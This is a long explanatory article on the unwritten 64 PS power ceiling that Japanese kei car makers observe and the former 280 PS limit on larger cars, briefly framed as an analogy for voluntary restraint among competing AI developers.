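# The Gentleman's Agreement on Kei Car Power and Voluntary Limits Among AI Developers

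## What is the power limit on kei cars, and where did it come from?

Kei cars (from *kei jidōsha*, "light automobile") are Japan's smallest legal class of car. The law limits their size and engine displacement, and owners pay less tax on them than on larger cars. Makers sell few abroad, but kei cars made up 38% of new cars sold in Japan in 2024, according to figures from the research firm Inovev cited in Jalopnik's *4 Kei Sports Cars That Prove You Don't Need Big Power To*.

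No mass-market kei car has a rated output above 64 PS. PS means metric horsepower, about 0.986 of an imperial horsepower, so 64 PS is 47 kW, and English-language writers often give it as 63 hp. Many ordinary kei cars have less, but the quick ones tend to have exactly 64 PS. Motor1's *Kei Cars Drag Race Is A 3-Cylinder Turbo Symphony* covers a race between five kei models that looked nothing alike but all had the same power. The figure has even carried over to electric kei cars, which have no displacement to limit. Nissan gave its Sakura, released in 2022, a 47 kW motor.

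No Japanese statute or ordinance sets a power limit for kei cars. The usual explanation is that the carmakers have a gentleman's agreement, a mutual understanding that is often unwritten and that no court or statute enforces. Japanese has a broader term, *jishu kisei* or self-restraint, for limits that an industry places on itself, often with a ministry's encouragement. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association (JAMA), the carmakers' trade body, uses self-restraint to hold kei cars to a top speed of 140 km/h. If a ministry encourages a limit through a non-binding request, which firms usually follow, this is called administrative guidance. Most writers understate how hard it is to establish which of these labels fits the 64 PS ceiling (the kei limit, for short).

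The kei car power limit is relevant to concerns about competition in AI. Frontier developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, may each fear that slowing down alone would give a rival the lead. Competing kei car makers have kept to the same power limit for more than 35 years without a law requiring it, though they clearly had the engineering to exceed it.

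### The kei class and its rules

The Japanese government created the class in 1949, when few households could afford a full-sized car. One aim was to build up a car industry, according to *軽自動車とは何か* ("What is a kei car?"), a Nikkan Kogyo Shimbun textbook chapter. The first limits were a body one metre wide and an engine of 150 cc, and officials loosened them in each of the next two years. The class began to grow only after 1955, when a revised ordinance allowed every engine 360 cc. That year the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) also announced a plan for a "national car". Honda, in its company history, credits that plan with early kei passenger cars such as Suzuki's Suzulight of October 1955 and the Subaru 360 of March 1958. The Subaru sold well, and other makers followed.

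Officials have enlarged the class three times since then to help makers move to cleaner four-stroke engines, give occupants more comfort, and make room for crash protection.

| In force from | Maximum length | Maximum width | Maximum height | Maximum displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 2.8 m | 1.0 m | 2.0 m | 150 cc (two-stroke: 100 cc) |
| 1950 | 3.0 m | 1.3 m | 2.0 m | 300 cc (two-stroke: 200 cc) |
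| 1951 | 3.0 m | 1.3 m | 2.0 m | 360 cc (two-stroke: 240 cc) |
| 1955 | 3.0 m | 1.3 m | 2.0 m | 360 cc |
| 1976 | 3.2 m | 1.4 m | 2.0 m | 550 cc |
| 1990 | 3.3 m | 1.4 m | 2.0 m | 660 cc |
| 1998 | 3.4 m | 1.48 m | 2.0 m | 660 cc |

The present rules also limit kei cars to four occupants and 350 kg of cargo. A vehicle that exceeds any of these six limits belongs to the next class up. Nikkan Kogyo Shimbun's list of the conditions does not include a power limit.

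The Japan Light Motor Vehicle and Motorcycle Association's *『自動車関係税制のあり方に関する検討会』ヒアリング説明資料* (2025), a submission to a government panel on car taxes, likewise describes the kei car as a minimal four-wheeler whose length, width, height and displacement are set by the rules. The association was arguing against any further tax on kei owners, so it had good reason to mention a legal cap on power if there had been one. Japanese regulators do cap the power of some other vehicles. MLIT's *道路運送車両の保安基準* (2025), the transport ministry's safety standards for road vehicles, require petrol mopeds of more than 50 cc to carry a device that keeps their output at or below 4.0 kW, but there is no equivalent requirement for kei cars.

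Kei car buyers get several benefits in return for accepting a small car. Since 1962, anyone buying a car in Japan has had to prove to the police that they have somewhere to park it, but many smaller municipalities waive this requirement for kei cars, according to Space Daily's *Since 1962, buying a car in Japan has meant first proving to* (2026). Kei cars are also cheaper to insure and well suited to Japan's narrow roads. JAMA's *知れば知るほど軽自動車いいね！*, a leaflet promoting kei cars, reports that municipal roads make up about 85% of the country's road network and are 3.9 metres wide on average.

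Tax seems to matter most, though. JAMAGAZINE's *日本（ニッポン）の軽自動車・その新しい魅力* (2015) reports a JAMA survey of people who had bought a new kei car in the previous two years. Some 72% had chosen the class mainly for economic reasons. Asked which ones, 84% named low tax, 66% fuel economy and 40% the cost of the compulsory inspection. So the makers' market depends heavily on a privilege that the government could withdraw. They have had more and more at stake as kei vehicles rose from 18.9% of all vehicles on Japan's roads in 1975 to 39.0% in 2015, by Nikkan Kogyo Shimbun's figures.

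### The power race of the 1980s

Kei makers had competed on power once before, in the late 1960s. Honda's N360 was taking customers from the ageing Subaru 360, so in 1968 Subaru released the Young SS, a version with a heavily modified engine that made 35 hp instead of the standard 25. Lancaster Insurance, a British classic car insurer, calls this a horsepower war in its history of the class, *Rules, O-Kei* (2023). In July 1970 Daihatsu's Fellow Max SS reached 40 PS, still within the 360 cc limit.

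That race ended without an agreement when the market for kei cars collapsed. During the 1970s the government reduced kei cars' privileges, extended compulsory inspections to them in 1973, and tightened emission standards in stages, which made the standards hard to meet with small two-stroke engines. Sales of kei passenger cars fell from 750,000 in 1970 to 150,000 in 1975, and Honda and Mazda stopped making them.

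The Suzuki Alto, the car that revived the kei class, was slow. Suzuki launched it in 1979 at 470,000 yen, with a 539 cc two-stroke engine that made 28 PS, according to the Japan Automotive Hall of Fame's *スズキ アルト* (2024). Suzuki sold it as a commercial vehicle, which spared buyers a 15.5% excise tax, and competitors soon did the same. For a few years, kei cars sold because they were cheap.

Then Japanese buyers grew richer, and makers began to fit kei cars with equipment and technology from larger cars. Two devices accounted for most of the increase in power. A turbocharger uses exhaust gas to drive a compressor, which pushes more air into the cylinders so that the engine can burn more fuel at each stroke. A multi-valve head has three or more valves per cylinder, where older designs had two. The larger total opening lets the cylinders keep filling at very high engine speeds.

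Both matter because an engine's power is its torque (turning force) multiplied by its speed of rotation:

P = 2π × n × T

where P is power in watts, n is revolutions per second and T is torque in newton metres (Nm). A turbocharger mainly raises T. Extra valves mainly raise the speed at which T starts to fall away.

Suzuki added these devices one after another. According to Japanese Nostalgic Car's *KEI HERO*, it put a turbocharged Alto on sale in 1985, with a single camshaft and an intercooler (a radiator that cools the compressed air to make it denser). A twin-camshaft version followed. In February 1987 Suzuki combined them all in the Alto Works, a three-cylinder hatchback. Knowling's *Wicked Alto Works* (2004) lists a turbocharger, an intercooler, two camshafts, four valves per cylinder, electronic fuel injection, and an output of 64 PS at 7,500 revolutions per minute. The Alto Works was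 the first kei car to reach 64 PS.

The formula shows where the power came from. The 1979 Alto made its 28 PS at 5,500 revolutions per minute, which works out to about 36 Nm of torque at that speed. The Alto Works made 64 PS at 7,500, or about 60 Nm. Torque had gone up by two thirds and engine speed by a little over a third, and the two together multiply power by 2.3. Displacement had hardly changed. (The older engine was a two-stroke, so the comparison is between two finished products and does not isolate the turbocharger.)

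The front-wheel-drive Alto Works weighed just under 600 kg, and Knowling puts its time to 100 km/h in the nine-second range. The speed limit for kei cars in the 1980s was 80 km/h, and the rules required a chime that sounded when the driver exceeded it. An official, or a carmaker concerned about the tax rules, might reasonably have questioned whether such a car belonged in a class meant for basic transport.

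Suzuki's rivals were competing too. Daihatsu had fast versions of its Mira. Subaru kept a two-cylinder engine in the Rex and added a supercharger, a compressor that the engine drives directly. Honda had returned to the class in 1985 with the Today. Lancaster Insurance names these cars but doesn't give their power outputs. If several makers had reached 64 PS by the end of 1989, the kei limit formalized a level they already shared. If only Suzuki had reached it, its competitors accepted a limit that still let them catch up.

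### A bigger engine with no more power

In 1990 the government raised the displacement limit from 550 to 660 cc. Sources differ on whether the change came on 1 January or in March. Within about five months, every major kei model had changed over. The highest power output on sale did not change, although 20 per cent more displacement should have raised it considerably and the small engines were already turbocharged.

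Suzuki's own engine is the cleanest case. Knowling gives the cylinders of the 1987 Alto Works a bore of 65 mm and a stroke of 55 mm. Japanese Nostalgic Car gives those of the 660 cc version a bore of 65 mm and a stroke of 66 mm. So the pistons were as wide as before and travelled exactly a fifth further. That takes three cylinders from 547 cc to 657 cc, the same displacements that Curbside Classic gives for the two cars. (Knowling's text has 543 cc for the earlier one, which does not match the bore and stroke he quotes.)

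| Car | Displacement | Rated output | Output per litre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzuki Alto, 1979 | 539 cc | 28 PS | 52 PS |
| Suzuki Alto Works, 1987 | 547 cc | 64 PS | 117 PS |
| Suzuki Alto Works, 1990 | 657 cc | 64 PS | 97 PS |

Output per litre more than doubled in eight years, then fell by a sixth in 1990. Manufacturers had been competing to raise power, so their engineers probably still knew how to match the earlier figure.

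Japanese Nostalgic Car goes further and reports that Suzuki's engineers got 77 horsepower from the 660 cc engine before the cap was introduced. This may be true, but the site names no source, and 77 is almost exactly 1.2 times the 64 hp cap. The figure could be a test-bench result, or someone could have calculated it from the cap. The engine could certainly have produced that much. Japanese Nostalgic Car reports that owners reliably get 120 horsepower from it with simple bolt-on parts, and a Suzuki engine of nearly the same displacement makes 80 hp in the British Caterham 7 160, the one car to break the kei limit openly.

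Two sports cars from 1991 also suggest that manufacturers were keeping to a shared limit. *Micro-cars!* (1992), a report in the Canadian newspaper North Shore News, lists both the Suzuki Cappuccino and the Honda Beat at 64 hp, although only the Cappuccino had a turbocharger and their engines were in different positions. Honda had to work hard to reach that figure without a turbocharger, while Suzuki could have exceeded it. If each company had built the most powerful engine it could, the two cars probably wouldn't have had the same power.

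The common account is that the makers took the highest output any of them then sold and made it the ceiling. The figure supports this, because anyone choosing a limit from scratch would probably have picked a rounder number than 64 PS or its equivalent, 47 kW, and Suzuki was already advertising a car with that output. When they adopted the ceiling, the makers gave up only further increases in power, since none had to withdraw or detune a model already on sale.

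The limit applies to the output a maker declares, and Curbside Classic says the 1990 car's power stayed the same only "nominally".

### Who set the limit, and when?

Most English-language writers attribute the limit to the Japanese government. Knowling describes the government as enforcing the 64 PS limit, and Japanese Nostalgic Car says it stepped in to stop carmakers from outdoing each other. Curbside Classic calls 64 hp the exact legal limit, and Jalopnik lists about 63 hp among the requirements for the class. The last two are wrong about the law, because the ordinance has no power requirement. Knowling and Japanese Nostalgic Car could still be right that the government pushed for the limit. If a ministry asked carmakers to stop at 64 PS and they complied, that would be non-binding administrative guidance, but a motoring journalist might well call it a government cap.

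In the other common version, the carmakers agreed on the limit among themselves because they feared that a horsepower race would defeat the purpose of a "people's car" and lead the government to cut kei cars' tax advantages. JAMA's speed ceiling for kei cars lends this version some support, as does the similar limit of 280 PS that the makers observed on larger cars from about 1989. Some accounts combine the two versions and include officials or lawmakers in the agreement.

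The two are compatible, and the timing makes it plausible that officials played a part. The kei limit first made a visible difference in the same revision that gave makers another 110 cc. A ministry could easily have asked for a quiet understanding that the extra displacement would not be used to make the cars faster, and the makers would have given up little by agreeing. This is conjecture, and it is unclear even which ministry would have asked. Lancaster Insurance attributes the kei rules to MITI, which oversaw industry, but they belong to an ordinance under the Road Transport Vehicle Act, which was the Ministry of Transport's responsibility.

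The limit may date from 1987 or 1990. Knowling writes that the Alto Works was the first kei car to reach the limit, which suggests that the limit already existed in 1987 and Suzuki built up to it. Lancaster Insurance dates the first restriction on power to March 1990. Japanese Nostalgic Car also places the government's intervention after Suzuki had enlarged the engine.

The later date fits the evidence better. The years 1987 to 1989 don't settle the question, because a maker who stopped at 64 PS might have been keeping to a limit or might have had nothing stronger ready from 550 cc. From 1990 the engines were a fifth larger but maximum power stayed at 64 PS, which is hard to explain without some restraint. An understanding could have existed earlier and gone unnoticed until the larger engines tested it. But if it came before the Alto Works, the odd figure of 64 would need another explanation.

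JDM4ALL's *Suzuki Alto Works* repeats a rumour that the Alto Works caused the limit. Japanese Nostalgic Car remarks on the coincidence and adds that the government never publicly gave the car's output as its reason. The match between the car's output and the limit is good circumstantial evidence that the number came from the car. The car may not have been the reason for setting a limit, though, because Daihatsu and Subaru were also raising power, and an official worried about the trend would have been looking at more than one car.

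Press reports from the time would help, but the closest is a North Shore News article from 21 February 1992, about two years after the change. The writer, who had seen the Beat and the Cappuccino at a motor show in Vancouver, states as fact that kei cars "are restricted to a maximum output of 64 hp" but does not say who restricts them. So by early 1992 the figure was well enough known to appear in a local Canadian paper.

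None of these accounts cites a ministry notice, a JAMA resolution, a statement by Suzuki or a Japanese newspaper from the time, and none quotes a person who took part. Such records may exist in a company archive or in the Japanese trade press of 1989 and 1990. Without them, nobody can document who proposed the limit, whether the makers ever met to discuss it, whether an official attended, whether anyone wrote it down, or what was supposed to happen to a maker that broke it.

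The word "agreement" goes a little beyond the evidence. The rated outputs and the absence of any rule limiting them are both documented. The makers could have met and agreed on 64 PS, but the same facts would fit if each maker saw how powerful the strongest car was, guessed that the ministry would dislike anything stronger, and expected the others to guess the same.

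## Why has the kei limit lasted?

Whoever chose the 64 PS limit, kei makers have kept to it through a change of body size, a large tax rise and the arrival of electric motors. Each maker may fear restarting the power race. Or perhaps hardly anyone wants a faster kei car, in which case makers would have little reason to exceed the limit.

### How many cars does it hold back?

The typical kei car is well below the limit. The Japan Light Motor Vehicle and Motorcycle Association's 2025 comparison of taxes across countries used 38 kW, or about 52 PS, as the output of an average kei car. JAMA's *軽自動車の使用実態調査報告書* (2024), which reports a 2023 survey of kei owners, found that 79% of kei passenger cars had an ordinary petrol engine without a turbocharger, 15% had a petrol turbo, and most of the rest were hybrids. Engines of 660 cc without a turbo rarely get near 64 PS, so the limit directly affects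 only about one kei car in six.

The limit does seem to affect kei cars aimed at people who enjoy driving. The Suzuki Alto Works, the Daihatsu Copen and the Honda S660 all stopped at exactly 64 PS. If each maker had simply given its fastest model as much power as buyers would pay for, the figures would vary, with perhaps 61 PS for one car and 72 PS for another.

The limit has also become tighter as kei cars have grown heavier. The first Alto Works had about 107 PS per tonne. The average kei passenger car now weighs 899 kg, according to the kei association, and would have 71 PS per tonne even with the most powerful engine on sale. Much of the extra weight came with the stricter crash tests of 1998. Officials allowed a larger body that year but left displacement at 660 cc because they expected better technology to make up the difference, and more power would have been one way to do that.

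### The Caterham exception

The Caterham Seven is a small open sports car based on a 1957 Lotus. Otani (2015), in *The 'Seven 160' Debuts in Japan, Built to Kei Car Standards*, describes the version that broke the power limit. It has a 658 cc turbocharged Suzuki engine and weighs 490 kg. Caterham made narrower rear wings to reduce its width to 1,470 mm, 10 mm under the kei width limit.

Caterham first sold the car in Japan in December 2013 as the Seven 130, with 64 PS, which was within the kei limit. It then re-released the car as the Seven 160 with 80 PS, the same as in Britain, and its Japanese specification sheet of June 2014 lists that figure. Japanese authorities reportedly prompted the change by telling the importer to keep the car at the 80 PS approved in Britain. The Seven 160 can also reach 160 km/h, above JAMA's voluntary ceiling of 140 km/h for kei cars.

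The Caterham's narrow wings suggest that it was designed to qualify as a kei car, though some accounts say nobody expected it to. BCCJ Acumen's *Motors Without Borders* (2013), a cover story in the magazine of the British Chamber of Commerce in Japan, also suggests that the car was planned. It credits the car to two decades of prodding by Justin Gardiner of Caterham Cars Japan, and adds that the project stayed secret for two years. Caterham's partner was Suzuki, which keeps the limit itself but helped to build the car that broke it. According to Autocar, however, the engine's standard output was 64 hp and Caterham raised it.

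The Caterham weakens the argument that the limit has lasted because the displacement rule makes extra power impractical. Caterham got a quarter more power from a Suzuki engine that was not even the latest design. Displacement does restrict how far a power race could go, because each further gain brings more heat, wear and fuel use, but it doesn't explain why Japanese carmakers all stop at 64 PS.

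Fuel economy rules may soon matter more. Mizuho Bank's *軽BEVの現状と海外展開可能性に関する考察* (2026), a research note on electric kei cars, shows that the best-selling kei models all fall short of the standards for fiscal 2030. Honda's N-BOX, for example, gets 21.6 km per litre and will need 27.8. This gives makers a good reason not to add power, but it is too recent to explain why the limit held in the 1990s.

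Daily Kanban's *Japan Hands British Caterham Unfair Advantage* (January 2017), written after a meeting with Gardiner at a Tokyo car show, predicted that Japanese buyers would soon get 20 more horsepower in their kei cars. Almost ten years later, no mass-market maker has followed Caterham.

Japan's kei makers had little reason to react to the 80 PS Caterham Seven 160, because it took no business from them. Caterham built 500 cars a year and sent a fifth of them to Japan, according to BCCJ Acumen's *First kei car hits race track* (2016). That is about 100 cars, in a class that sold 1.7 million in 2016. The Seven 160 cost 3.65 million yen before tax, nearly three times what the average buyer of a new kei car was paying, and it had no doors, roof, air conditioning or radio (Otani, *Test Drive*, 2015). By contrast, an 80 PS Alto in every Suzuki showroom would have threatened Daihatsu's and Honda's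 sales.

There is also no sign that the government punished the class for the Caterham. The kei tax rose in 2015, but a government panel had argued for the increase in November 2013, before the car went on sale. Caterham later replaced the Seven 160 with the slightly more powerful Seven 170, which still met the kei rules (Murray, 2021, *The Seven 170 is the lightest Caterham ever*). By then Caterham was Japanese-owned. CarExpert's *2022 Caterham Seven 170 is the lightest Seven yet* reports that its importer, VT Holdings, had bought the company earlier in 2021.

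### What the makers could lose

The most common explanation for the limit is the tax privilege. The owner of a new kei car pays 10,800 yen a year in vehicle tax, compared with 25,000 yen for the smallest ordinary car, with an engine of up to one litre. Over 13 years, the period the kei association uses in its comparisons, the difference comes to about 185,000 yen. Kei owners also pay less weight tax.

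Makers have good reason to think that kei cars could lose some of their privileged treatment if they gained a reputation for speed. Before 2015, the annual tax on a kei car was only 7,200 yen. The 2013 panel argued that kei cars had come close to small ordinary cars in price and weight. It also noted that local governments, which receive the tax, wanted it raised, partly because kei cars had grown in size and performance. American and European carmakers' associations had also long been asking Japan to end or review the privileged treatment.

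The tax on new kei cars went up by half in April 2015, an increase of 3,600 yen a year. Sales fell from 2.17 million in fiscal 2014 to 1.72 million in fiscal 2016, a drop of about a fifth. The kei association blames the tax increase, but it was probably not the only cause. Some buyers would have hurried to beat the deadline, and the general consumption tax had gone up a year earlier. Even so, the makers saw that a small tax increase might lose them many sales.

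This makes the privilege a plausible motive, but some of the evidence fits it badly:

- **The limit did not prevent the tax rise.** Local governments were complaining about performance when maximum power had not changed for more than 20 years. The rise might have been steeper without the limit, but nobody can check that.
- **The privilege has shrunk and the limit has not moved.** In 2014 a kei owner saved 22,300 yen a year compared with the owner of a one-litre car. Since October 2019, when the government cut the tax on new ordinary cars, the saving has been 14,200 yen. If the privilege were all that held the limit up, a cut of more than a third might have loosened it. On the other hand, makers that had just lost part of a privilege may have become more careful with the rest.
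- **The industry doesn't advertise its restraint.** The kei association's 2025 submission never mentions that makers voluntarily hold power down, which would have helped its case. Perhaps the makers would rather not draw attention to an understanding among competitors.

The tax also doesn't fully explain why each maker keeps the limit, though it explains why the makers as a group would want one. A maker that launched a faster kei car would keep all the extra sales but share the damage with the other makers if the government responded. The explanation works best for Suzuki and Daihatsu, which sell so many kei cars that they would bear much of the damage themselves.

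### A small group with a public number

Suzuki, Daihatsu, Honda, and a joint venture between Nissan and Mitsubishi now build nearly all kei cars, and Mizuho Bank describes the market as an oligopoly. Mazda's kei cars are rebadged Suzukis, and Toyota's and Subaru's are rebadged Daihatsus. Nissan and Mitsubishi buy their commercial kei models from Suzuki, so a maker that upset its rivals might also upset its customers. Foreign companies stayed out because they would have had to develop a car for rules that exist only in Japan.

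The makers also have a regular place to meet in JAMA's kei car committee, which has surveyed owners every two years since 1981. Suzuki chairs its planning group. The companies were therefore already working together on kei cars nine years before the engines grew to 660 cc, though this doesn't show that they discussed power there.

Each maker can easily see whether the others are keeping the limit. Car Throttle's *What Is A Kei Car?* describes the agreement as a cap on official figures. Makers print those figures in their catalogues and submit them to the transport ministry when they seek approval for a model, so an open breach would be public from launch day.

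If a maker secretly breached the limit by declaring less power than the car has, a rival could buy the car and measure it, and the maker couldn't advertise the extra power. Official tests might not catch the breach, though. In June 2024 the ministry announced that several carmakers had broken its testing rules, and Mazda had altered engine control software during power tests.

These conditions make the limit easy to keep once makers want to keep it, but they don't explain why makers want to. Many small industries with public specifications compete fiercely on those specifications.

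### What kei buyers want

JAMA asked 216 people who had recently bought a new kei passenger car what had mattered to them, and let them choose several answers.

| What mattered | Share of buyers |
|---|---|
| Style | 62% |
| Colour | 45% |
| Tight turning | 41% |
| Interior space | 38% |
| Fuel economy | 33% |
| Acceleration | 7% |
| Power | 7% |

Four years earlier, 13% had named power. Owners' driving habits also suggest little need for more of it. They drive about 400 km a month on average, and 45% never use an expressway, where they would miss the extra power most.

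Surveys like this are biased, because most people who want a fast car have bought something else. The seven per cent who cared about power are also a large group. People in Japan bought 1.32 million kei passenger cars in fiscal 2022, so if the survey is representative, more than 90,000 of those buyers cared about power, and one maker could profit greatly by selling to them.

Buyers' choices are better evidence. A turbocharger takes a kei car from roughly 50 PS to 64 PS, which the agreement allows, yet the share of kei owners with a turbocharged car has stayed at about 15% since 2015. Lack of money doesn't seem to be the main reason, because the average price of a new kei car in JAMA's surveys rose from 1.29 million yen in fiscal 2015 to 1.84 million in fiscal 2023. Over the same years, buyers moved towards the tallest body types, which have the most room inside and usually have sliding rear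 doors.

Makers can still compete on space, price, fuel economy, safety equipment and even how lively a car feels. The limit covers only maximum power, so an engine can have much more torque at low engine speeds and still peak at 64 PS. Honda's S660 made its greatest torque, 104 Nm, at 2,600 revolutions per minute, low enough for a driver to use in town. This freedom probably helps the limit last, because a maker with a better engine can still show buyers that it is better.

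### Electric kei cars

It is hard to tell whether makers of petrol kei cars limit power by choice or because of engineering constraints. Electric kei cars are a stricter test of restraint, because the displacement rule can't apply to them. The early kei rules included a power figure alongside the engine sizes, 1.2 kW in 1949 and 2 kW from 1950, presumably for electric vehicles, since 360 cc petrol engines made several times as much. The kei association records that officials dropped the figure in 1960, and the law now sets no limit on an electric kei car's power.

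Extra power is also cheap in an electric car, because software controls the motor's output. Mizuho Bank suggests that Japanese makers design one motor with power in reserve, then set its output low in kei cars and higher in small cars sold abroad. The bank takes for granted that the kei version would get the low setting.

That assumption has been safe so far. Mitsubishi's i-MiEV, the first electric kei car, had 47 kW in 2009, and the main models on sale in 2026 have the same power. The prices below are before subsidies, and the ranges come from the WLTC, a standard test cycle.

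| Car | Power | Maximum torque | Range | Starting price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan Sakura | 47 kW (64 PS) | 195 Nm | 180 km | 2.449 million yen |
| Honda N-ONE e: | 47 kW (64 PS) | 162 Nm | 295 km | 2.699 million yen |
| BYD Racco 200 | 47 kW (64 PS) | 160 Nm | 210 km | 2.145 million yen |
| BYD Racco 300 Plus | 47 kW (64 PS) | 160 Nm | 320 km | 2.398 million yen |

The Sakura has over a fifth more torque than the Racco, and range and price vary widely too. Power doesn't vary at all.

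The Racco is the most telling of these cars because its maker, BYD, had no part in whatever happened around 1990. BYD is a Chinese carmaker that began delivering passenger cars in Japan in 2023. Tsui (2026), in *BYD Is Building A Kei Car*, calls building a kei car a quest that arguably no other non-Japanese brand had completed.

BYD could surely have given the Racco more power. Its Seagull, a small hatchback sold in China, has a 55 kW motor. *BYD Racco launched in Japan* (Lye, 2026) gives the base Racco's weight as 1,160 kg, so it has only 55 PS per tonne, about half as much as the 1987 Alto Works. The 300 versions have a 60% larger battery, which can normally deliver more power, but BYD kept the same motor rating. These versions are heavier and take 4.4 seconds to reach 50 km/h, compared with 4.2 for the base model.

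BYD, a newcomer, kept to the limit even though it had never agreed to it. It seems unlikely that the company mistook the limit for the law, as Lye does in his launch report, because it had to get the car through Japanese approval.

BYD may also have wanted to stay on good terms with officials. Electric kei cars depend on the government for purchase subsidies as well as low tax. Nedelea reports in *BYD Is Winning Over Japan With A Very Japanese Kind Of EV* that the Sakura gets a larger subsidy than the Racco, which can make it cheaper despite its higher list price. A company hoping for better treatment would be unwise to break a limit that a ministry may have asked for.

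Or BYD may have seen nothing to gain from exceeding the limit. It is competing on price and range, with some success. Nedelea reports that the Racco sold 607 cars in October 2026 against the Sakura's 878. About 80% of early buyers chose the most expensive version, which costs some 350,000 yen more than the base model and has a bigger battery and better equipment but no extra power.

The Racco has been on sale for only four months, and its sales so far don't show which of these reasons mattered. But BYD's choice does show that by 2026 the limit was so well established that a newcomer could adopt it without having spent decades in committees with Suzuki and Daihatsu.

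Makers offer more power in cars of about this size when they are outside the kei class. Suzuki sells a wider Wagon R in India with a 998 cc engine. In October 2025 Honda showed a prototype of the Super-ONE, an electric hatchback based on its kei platform, and planned to sell it in Japan and abroad from 2026. Its flared wings make it too wide to be a kei car, and a boost mode raises the motor's output. Honda therefore had the technology and expected some Japanese drivers to want it, yet it limited the N-ONE e: to 47 kW. The comparison is imperfect because Honda may have wanted the wider body anyway, for grip or looks.

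### Is breaking the limit worth anything?

A sceptic could say that the limit has lasted because it barely constrains carmakers. Few owners choose a turbo, even fewer buyers say that power matters to them, and BYD found other ways to compete. On this reading, carmakers keep to 64 PS out of habit, because a kei car with 68 PS would sell no better, and the tax privilege and the committees do little to keep the limit in place.

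This is probably a good part of the explanation today. It explains 1990 less well, because makers had just spent several years racing to raise power and presumably thought power sold cars. Buyers have changed since then. People aged 60 or over made up about 32% of the main drivers of kei passenger cars in JAMA's survey for fiscal 2015 and 42% in fiscal 2023. The limit may have begun as real restraint and become easier to keep as the market aged and moved towards tall family cars. Habit alone still doesn't easily explain the limit on sports models, because their buyers would notice another 16 PS and some pay tuners to add it.

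The makers' planning records from the 1990s would be the most direct evidence of whether they kept to the limit because they feared the consequences of breaking it or because they had no interest in stronger engines. If engineers proposed stronger engines and managers turned them down because of the limit, it was restraining the makers, but if nobody proposed any, it probably wasn't.

Sales of the Super-ONE will also help explain why the limit has lasted. If many Japanese buyers give up the kei tax rate to get a quicker small car, makers are giving up profit by keeping their kei cars at 47 kW, and habit becomes a poor explanation for the limit.

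A change in the tax rules would be another test. In 2025 the government was reviewing how to tax car ownership, and one idea was to base the tax on weight and environmental performance. If light cars kept their low rate regardless of power, makers would have much less to fear from a power race. If they then released more powerful kei cars within a few years, that would suggest they had kept to the limit to protect their shared privilege.

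The clearest test would be if a company that sells many kei cars broke the limit. If its rivals matched the higher power within months, they probably already had stronger cars ready and were waiting for someone else to go first.

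## Why did the 280 PS limit on larger cars end in 2004?

Japan's carmakers have already given up one power limit. From about 1989, they rated no ordinary production car for the home market above 280 PS (206 kW, or 276 hp), though no law required this. The limit began within about a year of the kei limit and lasted roughly 15 years. Many of the same companies kept both.

Company releases show what the makers sold and when, but the evidence about their motives is weaker. Much of it comes from later journalism and from car enthusiasts who summarised Japanese news on English-language forums in 2004.

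### How the limit began

The carmakers had already agreed to limit speed. The Japan Times' *Why Japan finally got its foot off the brake* (2008) traces the industry's self-restraint to the mid-1970s, when police and government officials worried about *bōsōzoku*, street gangs that sped around on motorcycles and in cars. JAMA suggested that makers end their speedometer markings at 180 km/h and fit a limiter that cut fuel to the engine at that speed. Car Throttle's *The Japanese Gentleman’s Agreement Explained* dates the limiter to 1989 instead. The newspaper is the better source, and Car Throttle may have merged two measures that people usually mention together.

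The power limit followed a rise in road deaths. Deaths in Japan had fallen from 16,765 in 1970, according to government figures in Japan Today's *Japan road accident deaths fall to record low in 2020 due to virus*. But they rose again and passed 10,000 in 1988, according to The News Wheel's *Moments in Car History*, which draws on The Japan Times. JAMA believed that high speeds and deaths were directly linked, and it asked carmakers to limit power to about 280 PS.

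JAMA also wanted to prevent a power race, according to *JDM 280horsepower gentlemans agreement came to the end* (go go go, 2004), a post on a Subaru owners' forum that summarises a report in the Sankei newspaper.

Like the kei limit, the 280 PS limit matches the output of the most powerful car then on sale. In July 1989, Nissan launched a new Fairlady Z, a sports car sold abroad as the 300ZX, which produced 280 PS at 6,400 revolutions per minute (Nissan, *Fairlady Z 300ZX*, 2011). According to *Gentleman's Agreement removed* (GlobeCLK, 2004), an unsourced post on a Lexus forum, the makers set the limit at 280 PS because no Japanese car had more at the time.

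The ceiling could also have come before the car. All Andorra's *Nissan 300 ZX (Z32). Red version with tuning* lists the twin-turbo engine at 300 bhp (304 PS), at the same engine speed and with almost the same torque. It calls the Z the first car to go on sale after JAMA imposed the ceiling. All Andorra is a weak source and doesn't specify which country's version it describes. If it is right, though, Nissan held the Japanese car to a figure the makers had already chosen.

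The transport ministry's role is no clearer here than it was for the kei limit. The Japan Times reports official concern in the 1970s but credits JAMA with the suggestion, and The News Wheel does the same for the power limit. Neither mentions a ministry request, though the ministry could have expressed its wishes privately.

The only report of the ministry's position concerns the end of the limit. In an August 2004 forum post, GlobeCLK wrote that the ministry had come to see that lifting the limit would help the economy and the companies' image. If officials had to be persuaded, they had presumably supported the limit before, but one forum post is weak evidence for that.

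### Could a power limit reduce speed?

The 180 km/h limiter left little for a power limit to do about top speed. At a steady speed, a car needs power to push air aside and to overcome the rolling resistance of its tyres:

P = v × (½ × ρ × C × A × v² + f × m × g)

Here P is power in watts, v is speed in metres per second, ρ is air density, C is the drag coefficient, A is the car's frontal area, f is the rolling resistance coefficient, m is mass and g is gravitational acceleration.

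The 1989 Fairlady Z weighed 1,570 kg and had a drag coefficient of about 0.31. With an assumed 80 kg driver and typical values for frontal area (1.9 m²) and rolling coefficient (0.012), driving at 180 km/h, or 50 metres per second, takes about 44 kW to overcome air resistance and about 10 kW to overcome the tyres' rolling resistance. That is 73 PS at the wheels, so the engine must produce a little under 90 PS to allow for drivetrain losses.

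A car with less than a third of the permitted power could reach the speed limiter, and the highest legal speed in Japan was about 100 km/h. The 280 PS limit could therefore only affect how fast a car accelerated, or discourage makers from using speed to sell cars.

### Rated power and real power

The limit applied to the power that makers declared, and most enthusiasts believe that many cars had more. The usual example is the Nissan Skyline GT-R, a turbocharged coupé. Car Throttle puts the R32 generation at about 300 bhp and the later R34 at over 350, depending "on which sources you believe". The News Wheel credits Jalopnik writer Doug DeMuro with finding that the GT-R made about 320 hp, but neither article describes a test.

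Even a test might not settle the matter. A typical workshop dynamometer measures power at the wheels, so the operator has to add an estimate of the power lost in the gearbox and axles. Many surviving GT-Rs also have modified engines. In the thread that go go go started, another member claimed that some cars rated at 280 hp made close to that much at the wheels, but named no particular car or test. With a 15% loss, a common rule of thumb, that would mean about 330 hp at the engine.

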